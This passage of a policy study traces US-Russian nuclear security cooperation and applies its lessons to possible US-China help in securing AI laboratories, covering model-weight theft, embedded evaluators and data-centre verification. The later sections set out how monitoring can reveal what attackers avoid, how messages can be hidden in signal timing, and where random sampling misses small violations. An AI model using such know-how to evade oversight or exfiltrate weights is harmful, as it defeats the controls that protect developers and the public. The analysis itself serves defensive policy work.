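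In December 2008 Bodman and Sergei Kiriyenko, Rosatom's new head, reported to Bush that they had completed the material upgrades agreed at Bratislava (Perino 2008, *Statement by Press Secretary Dana Perino*). That agreement did not include the two closed plants.

### Why more buildings opened

The summit's clearest effect was on the warhead sites, because Russia offered the 15 extra sites after it. The Energy Department took seven and the Defense Department took eight. But Russia had begun to open the directorate's stores in 2002 and 2003, so Bratislava sped up a change already under way. *U.S. and Russia Sign Bratislava Accord* (2005), a page from the Energy Department agency that ran the programme, describes the accord as providing the first comprehensive plan for security upgrades at both Rosatom and Defence Ministry sites.

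New rules for visits also helped in the weapons complex. The Energy Department and Rosatom had worked out alternatives to ordinary access, including remote video, and GAO reports that these let work go ahead in sensitive buildings that American teams had been unable to enter. The alternatives were close to the assurances that the department's reviewers had rejected in the late 1990s. Part of the progress after 2003 therefore came because the Americans were willing to see less of the sites.

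Under the access agreement of 2001, the department gave Rosatom a list of approved visitors. By 2006 the list had 185 names, compared with the group of about 30 that American officials had proposed in 2000. Rosatom enforced the list strictly. GAO's auditors were not on it, and Rosatom told them so only after they had arrived in Russia. It barred them from every site it controlled, including some that GAO had visited in earlier years, so they visited only four institutes outside its control.

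The United States paid for this work, and the joint plan let the two sides budget several years ahead. By September 2006, the Energy Department had spent $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material, about a tenth of it outside Russia. But in 2001 and 2002, before the two sides agreed on access, the Americans had gained access to few buildings despite extra funding.

Terrorism may also have changed Russian views on access. GAO mentions terrorist attacks and a rising threat in Russia, which led the Energy Department to consider whether the sites could hold off a larger group of attackers. Managers at all four institutes GAO visited planned to move the guards closer to the nuclear material. The threat, the summit and the new rules came within a few years of one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

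### What stayed closed

GAO does not name the two closed material sites, but describes them as the places where Russia assembled and took apart its warheads. They were most likely the plants at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny. Russia once had four such plants, but it was ending warhead work at the other two, Avangard and Zarechny, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, later counted only two. The Energy Department believed the closed sites had many buildings containing hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. By comparison, the 175 buildings it called secured in Russia and other countries held about 300 tonnes.

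In November 2004 the United States tried reciprocity, showing senior Russian officials some of its most sensitive weapons sites, including Pantex in Texas, the only American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Rosatom would not show the Americans the Russian equivalents. It also rejected offers of help that required less access or none, and said it was not interested in working together at these plants.

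Fear of visitors alone cannot explain that last refusal. Rosatom may have distrusted the equipment, objected to saying even roughly what needed protection, or thought that Russia should pay for security at its own warhead plants. GAO cites only the sensitivity of the work.

Rosatom was also wary of cameras. The Energy Department had developed a monitoring system that let Russian officials check that guards were at their posts and that staff followed the rules. Five sites outside Rosatom's control had it by September 2006. Rosatom refused to have it at any of its own sites, so 367 cameras that the department had bought in advance stayed in storage, which had cost about $270,000 since 2002. Rosatom's reason is not public. It may have feared that Americans could see the pictures, or its managers may just have disliked being watched by their superiors.

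Access for construction did not guarantee access afterwards. The Americans finished their work at one site in 1998, but Russia kept them out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 on it. By 2007, neither American department had agreed with the Ministry of Defence on how to visit the permanent warhead stores once the upgrades were finished.

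### From the 2012 refusal to the Moscow meeting

In September 2006, while the Bratislava work was still under way, Rosatom's deputy head said that Russia no longer needed American assistance and would find it easier to pay for its own projects. But managers at three of the four institutes that GAO visited worried about the cost of maintaining the equipment.

On 10 October 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the Nunn-Lugar agreement, due to expire the next year, no longer suited Russia. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, explained this by saying that Russia now had much more money, wanted to work as an equal, and had already thought about leaving in 2006 (von Twickel, 2012, *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near*). After talks in Moscow that August, Senator Lugar had understood that the Russians wanted to amend the agreement, not end it.

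The agreement expired in June 2013. The Russian Defence Ministry left the programme, which ended work at warhead sites, but the Energy Department and Rosatom continued under a 2003 multilateral agreement. In September 2013 the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear research, under which they could share the cost of joint security projects.

In practice the work slowed almost at once. In March 2014, as Russia was taking over Crimea, Anne Harrington, who ran nonproliferation programmes at the Energy Department, said that its efforts in Russia had stalled since the agreement expired and that the crisis in Ukraine might delay them further (Guarino (2014), in *U.S. Nuclear Security Efforts in Russia Stalled Amid Ongoing Ukraine Crisis*). Over the next few months the department held back several projects that would have sent Russian scientists to American laboratories and Americans to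 Russia, according to Oswald (2015), in *Chill With Russia Brings Nuclear Insecurity*.

In December 2014, Russian officials told their American counterparts at a meeting in a Moscow hotel that Rosatom would accept no more Energy Department help with security at its sites. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* takes this account from the Boston Globe. It also reports that Congress provided none of the $92.3 million the department had requested for work in Russia in 2015.

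Russia's decision left some projects incomplete. GAO, which reviewed the whole programme in February 2020, describes a site where workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fence, guard towers and sensors. At another site, the Americans had set aside $1 million to move the guards' building closer to the material and $300,000 for new alarm software, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing the contracts.

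### How much was due to fear of espionage

Russian officials complained most consistently about being treated as a recipient of aid. They had made much the same complaint in 2006, and it fits their other actions in autumn 2012. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had to close its Russian operations on 1 October, and the ministry told UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to finish its programmes by the end of the year. In both cases it argued that Russia should now be a donor. Ryabkov denied any link with Nunn-Lugar, but his own argument was very similar. A source in the Defence Ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that the Defence Ministry liked the programme and had no other money for the work, so Russia's leaders evidently thought ending the country's dependence was worth losing that money.

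Russia had a narrower complaint about liability. The old agreement protected the US government and its contractors from almost all claims if something went wrong on Russian soil. Russia had accepted these terms when it was weak, and Guarino cites them as one reason it let the agreement expire. But Russia then allowed the Energy Department to continue under the multilateral agreement, which also gave Americans legal protection. Liability therefore helps explain why the old agreement ended in 2013, but not why the work stopped 18 months later.

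GAO attributes the December 2014 decision to American sanctions over Ukraine, and the timing supports this. Rosatom blamed Washington for cancelling the scientists' visits earlier that year, while Republicans in Congress blamed Moscow. Both governments had been cutting back, although only Russia stopped the security upgrades, and the work had already stalled before the Crimean crisis. The dispute over Ukraine probably ended a programme that had little support left.

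Russia's fear of foreign influence is harder to separate from its fear of spying. The Foreign Ministry accused USAID of interfering in Russian politics, which is different from stealing secrets, but security officers may have worried about both. Rose Gottemoeller, by then an under secretary of state, told Oswald that Russia's hesitation about further work was related to "internal political noise". She may have meant pressure from the security services but did not say so.

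No Russian official in these accounts gave espionage as a reason for ending the programme, although Russia had publicly linked spying to its break with the Peace Corps in 2002 and could have made the same accusation here. Some people presumably did fear that the programme gave Washington too much sensitive information, since Alexander Khramchikhin, a military analyst in Moscow, dismissed such fears. The co-financing agreement of September 2013 is stronger evidence that espionage was not the main worry, because a government concerned chiefly about American visitors would have been unlikely to agree to new joint projects three months after the old agreement expired.

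The timing also counts against espionage as the main reason cooperation ended. The FSB had suspected the visitors since at least the mid-1990s, and the programme grew anyway. By 2012 Russia had more money and most of the large jobs were finished, so it gained less from letting Americans in. Suspicion that Moscow had once tolerated may then have been enough to stop anyone there from defending the programme. On the public evidence, fear of espionage largely determined which buildings Americans could enter but was a secondary reason the programme ended. The FSB's advice to the Kremlin is not public and could change this judgment.

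### What the programme left behind

GAO's 2020 review covers the 25 nuclear material sites where the programme was still active in 2010, but not the warhead sites. American specialists told the auditors that the upgrades had significantly improved security. They estimated that they had completed 90 percent of the projects at one site and less at others. GAO could not calculate a total because the Energy Department's records were incomplete. The department had also finished, or mostly finished, at least 10 of 11 national projects, which included new regulations, training and secure transport.

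American teams rated how well each site could look after its own systems, including maintenance, training and testing. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and low ratings fell by about half, but many sites still had low ratings. In their final reports, the teams expressed concern about problems including slow guard forces, poor testing and uncertain funding.

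Almost everything the Americans know about conditions inside the sites dates from 2014 or earlier. They do not know whether the unfinished fence was completed, whether the radiation detectors still work or whether staff follow the newer rules. Russia declined to let GAO interview its officials or site managers. The CIA did not give GAO the threat information it asked for, so GAO's public review may also leave out things that the American government knows.

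The outside experts GAO interviewed worried most about theft by employees. They thought Russian managers would maintain the fences and guards but neglect the inventories and checks that catch insiders. One said the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which may have reduced the danger for now. Such control resembles the Soviet method, which depends on the people keeping watch being honest and alert.

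The Stimson Center's analysis, from about 2021, is more optimistic. It notes that Russia now publishes many of its security rules and purchases, and estimates that the country spends at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. But it reports that some sites have never physically measured all their material. In 2017 investigators found that a contractor had built a poor perimeter around a nuclear site and that the manager had accepted and paid for it. The next year the authorities detained employees at Sarov for connecting a laboratory supercomputer to the internet to mine cryptocurrency. Public records can show that a site bought a fence, but unless somebody investigates, they are much less likely to show whether the fence is any good.

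### Conditions for starting again

A few activities continued after 2014. The Energy Department finished some existing contracts and kept working with Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, on 11 regulations. It treated this as an exchange with shared costs, not as aid. Norway, Japan and Italy also kept running smaller projects with Russia.

GAO's interviewees said that Russia would discuss nuclear security only if the United States also discussed nuclear energy, safety and science, which it had been unwilling to do. They expected Russia to insist on equal status, so any new work would be mainly training and technical exchanges. Even these would be hard to arrange on equal terms, because many Russian sites could not pay for their staff to travel.

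American law is another obstacle. Since the 2015 budget, Congress has largely barred the Energy Department from paying for new security work in Russia. The secretary of energy could at first waive the ban in the national interest. Congress later limited waivers to cases of urgent nuclear threat in Russia and required the secretaries of defense and state to agree. No energy secretary had used the waiver by the time of GAO's review.

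The prospects have worsened since then. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2025 it withdrew from the plutonium disposal agreement it had suspended in 2016. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that American teams have returned to the Russian sites.

### Spying without visits

Russian intelligence could target American nuclear laboratories without exchange visits. In August and September 2022, a Russian hacking group called Cold River made fake login pages for Brookhaven, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore and emailed their scientists, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russian hackers targeted U.S. nuclear scientists* (2023). Reuters relied on internet records and five cybersecurity experts. Maria Zakharova of the Russian Foreign Ministry replied that there was "no evidence given, no facts" (Insurance Journal's *Russia Criticizes Reuters Story on Russian Hackers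 Targeting U.S. Nuclear Scientists* (2023)).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of U.S. National Laboratories* (2022) describes an attack on Brookhaven that July by Calisto, another name for the same group. The hackers apparently used stolen passwords to read documents on nuclear accountability in Russia and other countries. Brookhaven was one of the laboratories that had helped secure Russian sites, so the hackers may have been trying to learn what the Americans knew about Russia's nuclear material.

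In July 2026 news outlets reported a new Russian campaign against American nuclear scientists. That description comes from a CNN story (Lyngaas, *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails*). The official warning behind it, *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign* (2026), which NSA issued with the FBI and allied services, lists energy, education, government and the defence industry among the targets, but not nuclear scientists. It says that a group called Laundry Bear had exploited a flaw in the Zimbra email system since at least July 2025. Opening a message was enough to start a program that tried to copy 90 days of the victim's email and the organisation's whole address directory.

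The claim about nuclear targets comes from the security company Proofpoint. Its *TA488 Targets Zimbra Mailservers with Half-Click Exploits* reports that the group targeted "nuclear installations" in the United States, and a Proofpoint researcher told CNN that the hackers were interested in nuclear fusion. Proofpoint does not name the installations or say that any handled weapons. The evidence that Russian hackers targeted nuclear weapons scientists is therefore stronger for 2022, when Livermore was among the targets, than for 2026.

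## What visitors could learn inside an AI laboratory

Inspecting a plutonium vault at Mayak did not let an American engineer take any plutonium home, but a foreign adviser who came to improve security at an AI laboratory could leave remembering some of what the laboratory wanted to protect. The adviser could also use other things learned there to attack the laboratory from abroad. This is a problem for joint hardening, in which rival states would help each other, or act in parallel under an agreement, to protect AI laboratories against theft and sabotage. The nuclear record is a good guide to joint hardening only where visitors would need similar access and learn similar things.

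### What an AI laboratory has to protect

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. The report defined five levels of security and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack the weights.

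The public work since then has mostly produced plans and standards. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described a task force of about 40 people who wanted to make Level 5, the highest security level, available to American laboratories within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories. The group's draft rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), contain 43 controls, with a target of 2028 or 2029. The rules start with buildings, hardware and staff, which laboratories have to plan years ahead.

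Laboratories also have to protect their training methods, the know-how that makes one model better than another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes another set of five levels. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A visitor could pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

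### What a security adviser would ask to see

Like the American teams in Russia, an adviser would start by asking where the valuable material was and how a thief could reach it.

| What the adviser asks about | Why the adviser needs it | What a rival service gains |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | To put the strongest barriers close to them | A list of targets |
| Network layout | To find and close routes to the weights | The same routes |
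| Staff access rights | To reduce the number of people who can copy the weights | Names of people to recruit or impersonate |
| Monitoring | To judge whether anyone would notice a theft | Knowledge of what goes unnoticed |
| Known flaws | To decide what to fix first | Ways in that work until someone fixes them |

Some of this information would stay useful longer than the rest. A laboratory can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but rebuilding a network takes much longer. An employee with debts or a grievance will probably still have them a year after the visit.

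Advisers could also find flaws that the laboratory did not know about. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the American company Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such discoveries are a good reason to invite an adviser, but a dishonest one could report some flaws and keep others secret for his own government to use, and the laboratory would have no way to tell.

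### The four reasons for entry

US Energy Department officials wanted to enter Russian buildings to confirm what was there, design a suitable security system, and check that it was installed properly and that staff used it. The same reasons apply to AI laboratories, though some of the work needs less access.

An adviser would have to know which computers held the most valuable model, but would not have to see the weights. The laboratory could identify each copy by its hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and does not reveal its contents. However, the laboratory could not prove that it had listed every copy. A plutonium plant can in principle find a shortage by weighing its stock, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

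Engineers could do much of the design work remotely, because good security advice is often the same everywhere. Chinese engineers can read the SL5 standard without visiting an American laboratory. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a new kind of building for running finished models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data cables. Foreign engineers could help design one before it held any secrets, as Americans did with the new store at Novosibirsk. RAND says builders could use proven technology, but it still recommends detailed design and prototypes. The building would have limited connections and fixed software, which would probably not suit researchers who change their programs every day. An adviser protecting an existing research laboratory would need its actual network plan.

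Checking the installation might be harder than in Russia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could easily confirm that a data centre was secure enough to prevent chip theft, but might struggle to do so for the much higher security that model weights require. A photograph can show that a site has a new steel door but not that a server is set up correctly, and an administrator could change the server's settings minutes after an inspector left.

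To check that staff used the system properly, an adviser would want to stage a theft and see who noticed. The test would show the adviser how the laboratory monitors for theft, which is perhaps what an attacker would most want to know. The laboratory could instead hire testers from its own country and share only the results, much as Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo proposed that Russian teams act as the thieves at Russian sites. The foreign partner would then have to trust the testers' report.

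### Differences from the nuclear sites

In Russia, a spy who learned about an unlocked gate still had to get a thief to the gate. A hacker who learns of a software flaw can exploit it the same day from another continent. If the flaw is in a common program, he can also attack other organisations that run it. Sending home the visitor who learned of the flaw, or refusing him a second visa, would do little to limit the damage.

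Knowledge of defence is also more useful to attackers at AI laboratories than at nuclear sites. American engineers could show Russians how to build a better fence without helping them break into Los Alamos. But an engineer who explains how an AI laboratory detects hackers also explains what hackers should avoid. The adviser's government would take a risk too. If an American told a Chinese laboratory to watch for a particular method of attack, Chinese officials might conclude that American agencies knew the method and perhaps used it.

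Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss similar risks in joint safety research. A rival might learn sensitive information, improve its own AI or plant a backdoor in jointly built software. The last risk resembles the FSB source's fear that American fencing came packed with spy equipment. But they also give an example of successful sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some advice on protecting AI is probably just as safe to share, especially if it is already in a public standard.

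Another difference is that Minatom was a ministry and could consent to visits to its own sites, while the main American AI laboratories belong to private companies, which fear domestic competitors as well as foreign governments. These companies may also spend less on security than their country would like. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on protection. An agreement that put the same duty on every company could remove that disadvantage, but each would still have reasons to keep inspectors away from its training methods.

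American funding gave Russian institutes a reason to accept visitors. Washington and Beijing could offer each other's laboratories little inducement of that kind, because neither country needs the other's money. However, the Americans had demanded access partly to show Congress that nobody had wasted the money, and that reason would disappear if each country paid for its own security. Each would still want to know whether the other was keeping its promises, but it might accept weaker evidence than GAO had wanted.

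### Similarities to the nuclear sites

The United States and Russia both feared that terrorists or smaller states would get nuclear material. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, who could use a stolen copy against either country.

But this shared interest is weaker in AI because each partner is also a likely thief. The United States did not need to steal Russian plutonium because it had plenty of its own. The SL5 standard is meant to stop priority operations by "the world's most cyber-capable institutions", which surely include American and Chinese intelligence agencies. An adviser who helped a rival meet that standard would be helping to keep out his own government. He would have less reason to withhold advice on stopping ordinary criminals.

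Secrecy laws would limit visits in both countries. Bucknall and colleagues note that American researchers who work with foreigners may have to consult a federal list of controlled exports, which includes encryption software. An American who explained a security product to a Chinese laboratory might therefore need a licence. China's Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security. As at Sarov, a manager who wanted help could face legal trouble over what the helpers saw.

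Security officials could also stop visits, as the FSB did. Either government could refuse visas. Chinese officials could probably tell a company to decline a delegation, and American officials could use export rules or pressure the company informally. Officials in both countries, like the FSB, would be unable to tell from a visitor's questions whether he was an adviser or a spy.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

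American AI companies have recently let a few outsiders work inside their offices to judge the risks of their models. These arrangements show how much the companies withhold even from people they invite. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

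Under terms quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) in a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories, including customer data, privileged legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks.

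These categories can cover a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep back information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee questioned the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined to provide the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A company that would not show this material to a committee in an allied country would be very unlikely to show it to an adviser from China.

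OpenAI set tighter limits. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, each screened and approved by OpenAI, have six weeks on site, starting in December, and use devices that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

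Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay by six people over four months. They can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Toevs met a similar rule at Sarov, where the head of security crossed names off visitors' lists.

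Under another of Apollo's conditions, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In Russia, a director's signed certificate could replace a visit. Apollo's staff are already inside the building, but they may still need a statement from the company before they can report what they heard.

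Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators notice what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to meet other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

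These evaluators pose less risk than foreign advisers would in joint hardening, because the companies chose them and they do not work for a rival government. They still add some risk, because anyone who holds a laboratory's secrets becomes a target. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a thief who broke into METR might learn about all four. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May it saw attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data through a connection it had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A foreign adviser's notes would need at least as much protection as METR's data.

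### Proposals for checking sites without revealing secrets

Researchers have proposed ways to check AI data centres that would show an inspector less than a visit would. Most would verify what a country was doing with its computers, and only some would help show that its model weights were secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists counting chips and comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. A large difference could reveal hidden chips, but not whether a thief could copy the weights.

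Other proposals use network taps, devices that record data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. Inspectors would learn most from taps on the connections between chips, but these would be very difficult to install. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would reveal less. If a tap could also send data, an inspector might use it to fill most of a computer's memory with known data and then request that data back, to check that the memory held little else.

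Random samples are better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose a country hides forbidden work in 300 records and an inspector examines one record in every hundred, chosen at random. The inspector has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing all 300, but a 99 percent chance of missing a training method hidden in a single record.

The most detailed of these designs tries to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable between the computers and the outside world and calculating hashes of the data that passes. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which the operator would send to a special facility. The facility would check that the data matched the hash and complied with the agreement, without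 showing the contents to the auditor. Altered data would fail the check, because even a small change produces a different hash.

Hashes alone would not catch a message hidden in the timing of the signals or in the labels that computers attach to data, so the design adds a gateway that removes these hidden channels. The design also tries to avoid the trust problem that arose with the plutonium-measuring machine at Sarov. A simple optical splitter copies the light in each cable, so the two sides do not need a processor that both trust. When they need a random number, they generate it together so that neither can choose the result.

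A gateway like this could help with security as well as verification, since a hacker who reached the weights would find it harder to send them out unnoticed. It would not stop an employee from memorizing a training method and taking it elsewhere. As of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had not built the gateway, but they expected a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to work on together, and engineers could do much of it on test equipment that holds no secrets.

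## What the nuclear record predicts for joint hardening by the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to help each other protect AI laboratories. By December 2026 their agreements on AI covered talks, warnings of serious incidents and human control of military decisions. The nuclear record suggests that they could exchange general security advice, and that each might accept proof of protections the other installs for itself. It also suggests that foreign engineers would stay outside the leading laboratories, even if both presidents supported cooperation.

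### The talks of 2026

When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again in Washington in September, and late on the 25th the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and the State Council uses "AI". Yet the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be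 serious enough for the channel, or what each country would tell the other.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing how a model behaves does not protect it against theft, but officials already exchanging advice on testing could start exchanging advice on security too.

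Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stresses their disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's later statement that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how that would work by the end of the month. Neither government has announced any plan to protect model weights together or to visit the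 other's laboratories.

### Accusations of theft and spying

About two weeks before the Washington summit, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, according to Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). Distilling a model means sending it many questions and training another model on its answers. The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) lists six accused companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which allegedly used millions of exchanges. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

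Joint hardening would not settle this dispute, because the main American complaint in 2026 was about distillation, a kind of copying that has no counterpart at a plutonium store. A company can distil a model while posing as an ordinary customer, so stronger barriers around the weights would not prevent it.

The Chinese accusations concern American software. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China's national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor, or hidden means of access, in Anthropic's model Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. CISS worries that such moves on both sides could undermine the talks. They would also make joint hardening harder, because a company that bans an American model is unlikely to install an American alarm system.

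The Straits Times reports that the board of the chipmaker Nvidia was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Even if the suspicions are unfounded, the story gives American counterintelligence officers a reason to be wary of friendly contact between the two countries' technology industries.

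### Proposals for joint security

Bucknall and colleagues come closest to proposing joint hardening. They suggest that rival countries could develop shared standards for securing model weights while each company kept its own defences secret. Researchers could work together on encryption, on specifications for the tamper-resistant hardware that holds the keys, and on ways for a third party to check a company's security without access to the weights. They cite as precedents nuclear safeguards inspections and international encryption standards, which countries write together and then apply in their own secret systems. They also warn that a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly designed checking method and use it later to fake compliance. To prevent this, they suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

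RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It draws on the American decision to share the idea of electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped. Similar cooperation with China and Pakistan failed partly because it lacked this history of contact. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND concludes that American experts should get to know Chinese ones now but should mostly avoid technical subjects, because much of what makes AI safer also makes it more capable. They could instead discuss how to manage risks and report incidents, which Chinese rules on AI already require companies to do.

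Most other proposals are about as modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical good practice without negotiating a treaty. It recommends sending senior officials and technical experts to meetings together, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) cites American and Soviet work on nuclear safety and proposes joint research, incident reporting and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, suggests an emergency telephone line and an agreed definition of the threats that would justify slowing AI development.

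*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) goes much further, arguing that both countries should back a single laboratory. At the other extreme, NIPP, an American defence policy institute, interprets China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to compete with British and American safety institutes (NIPP, 2026).

The nuclear lock is an encouraging precedent but a poor guide to site visits, because an American could explain an early lock without seeing a Soviet weapon. The Nunn-Lugar record, which covers 20 years of attempts to get foreigners into secret buildings, is a harder test.

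### Six predictions

The table applies six patterns from US–Russian nuclear security cooperation to joint hardening by the United States and China. Each prediction is conditional, since the two governments may never try joint hardening.

| Condition | Prediction | Nuclear case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries allow some visits | Visitors enter ordinary data centres but not the places that train unreleased models | Russia's weapons buildings and naval fuel stores | Either country opens a leading training site first |
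| Negotiators leave out the security services | The services object once named visitors apply | The FSB after ministries took over the talks | Visits go ahead on time with no objection |
| One government demands entry before any other work | Work stops at the leading laboratories | The American suspension of September 1999 | The other government opens a leading laboratory within two years |
| The same few engineers make every visit | They see more than changing delegations do | The four Americans who worked with the Russian Navy | Changing delegations get as far at similar sites |
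| Both presidents follow the work personally | More sites open, but the leading laboratories stay closed | The Bratislava summit of 2005 | No more sites open, or the leading laboratories open too |
| Relations break down | Visits end within about a year, however well the engineers get on | The Russian decision of December 2014 | Visits continue through new sanctions or a military crisis |

Russia's civilian institutes and naval fuel stores opened well before its warhead plants, and that order is the useful finding for joint hardening by the United States and China. The nuclear figures cannot supply odds. In 2001 Americans could not enter 73 percent of the buildings in Russia's weapons complex, but one ministry owned those buildings and one law covered them, so a single decision in Moscow could close dozens at once. The percentage therefore cannot be used as the chance that a Chinese laboratory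 would refuse a visitor.

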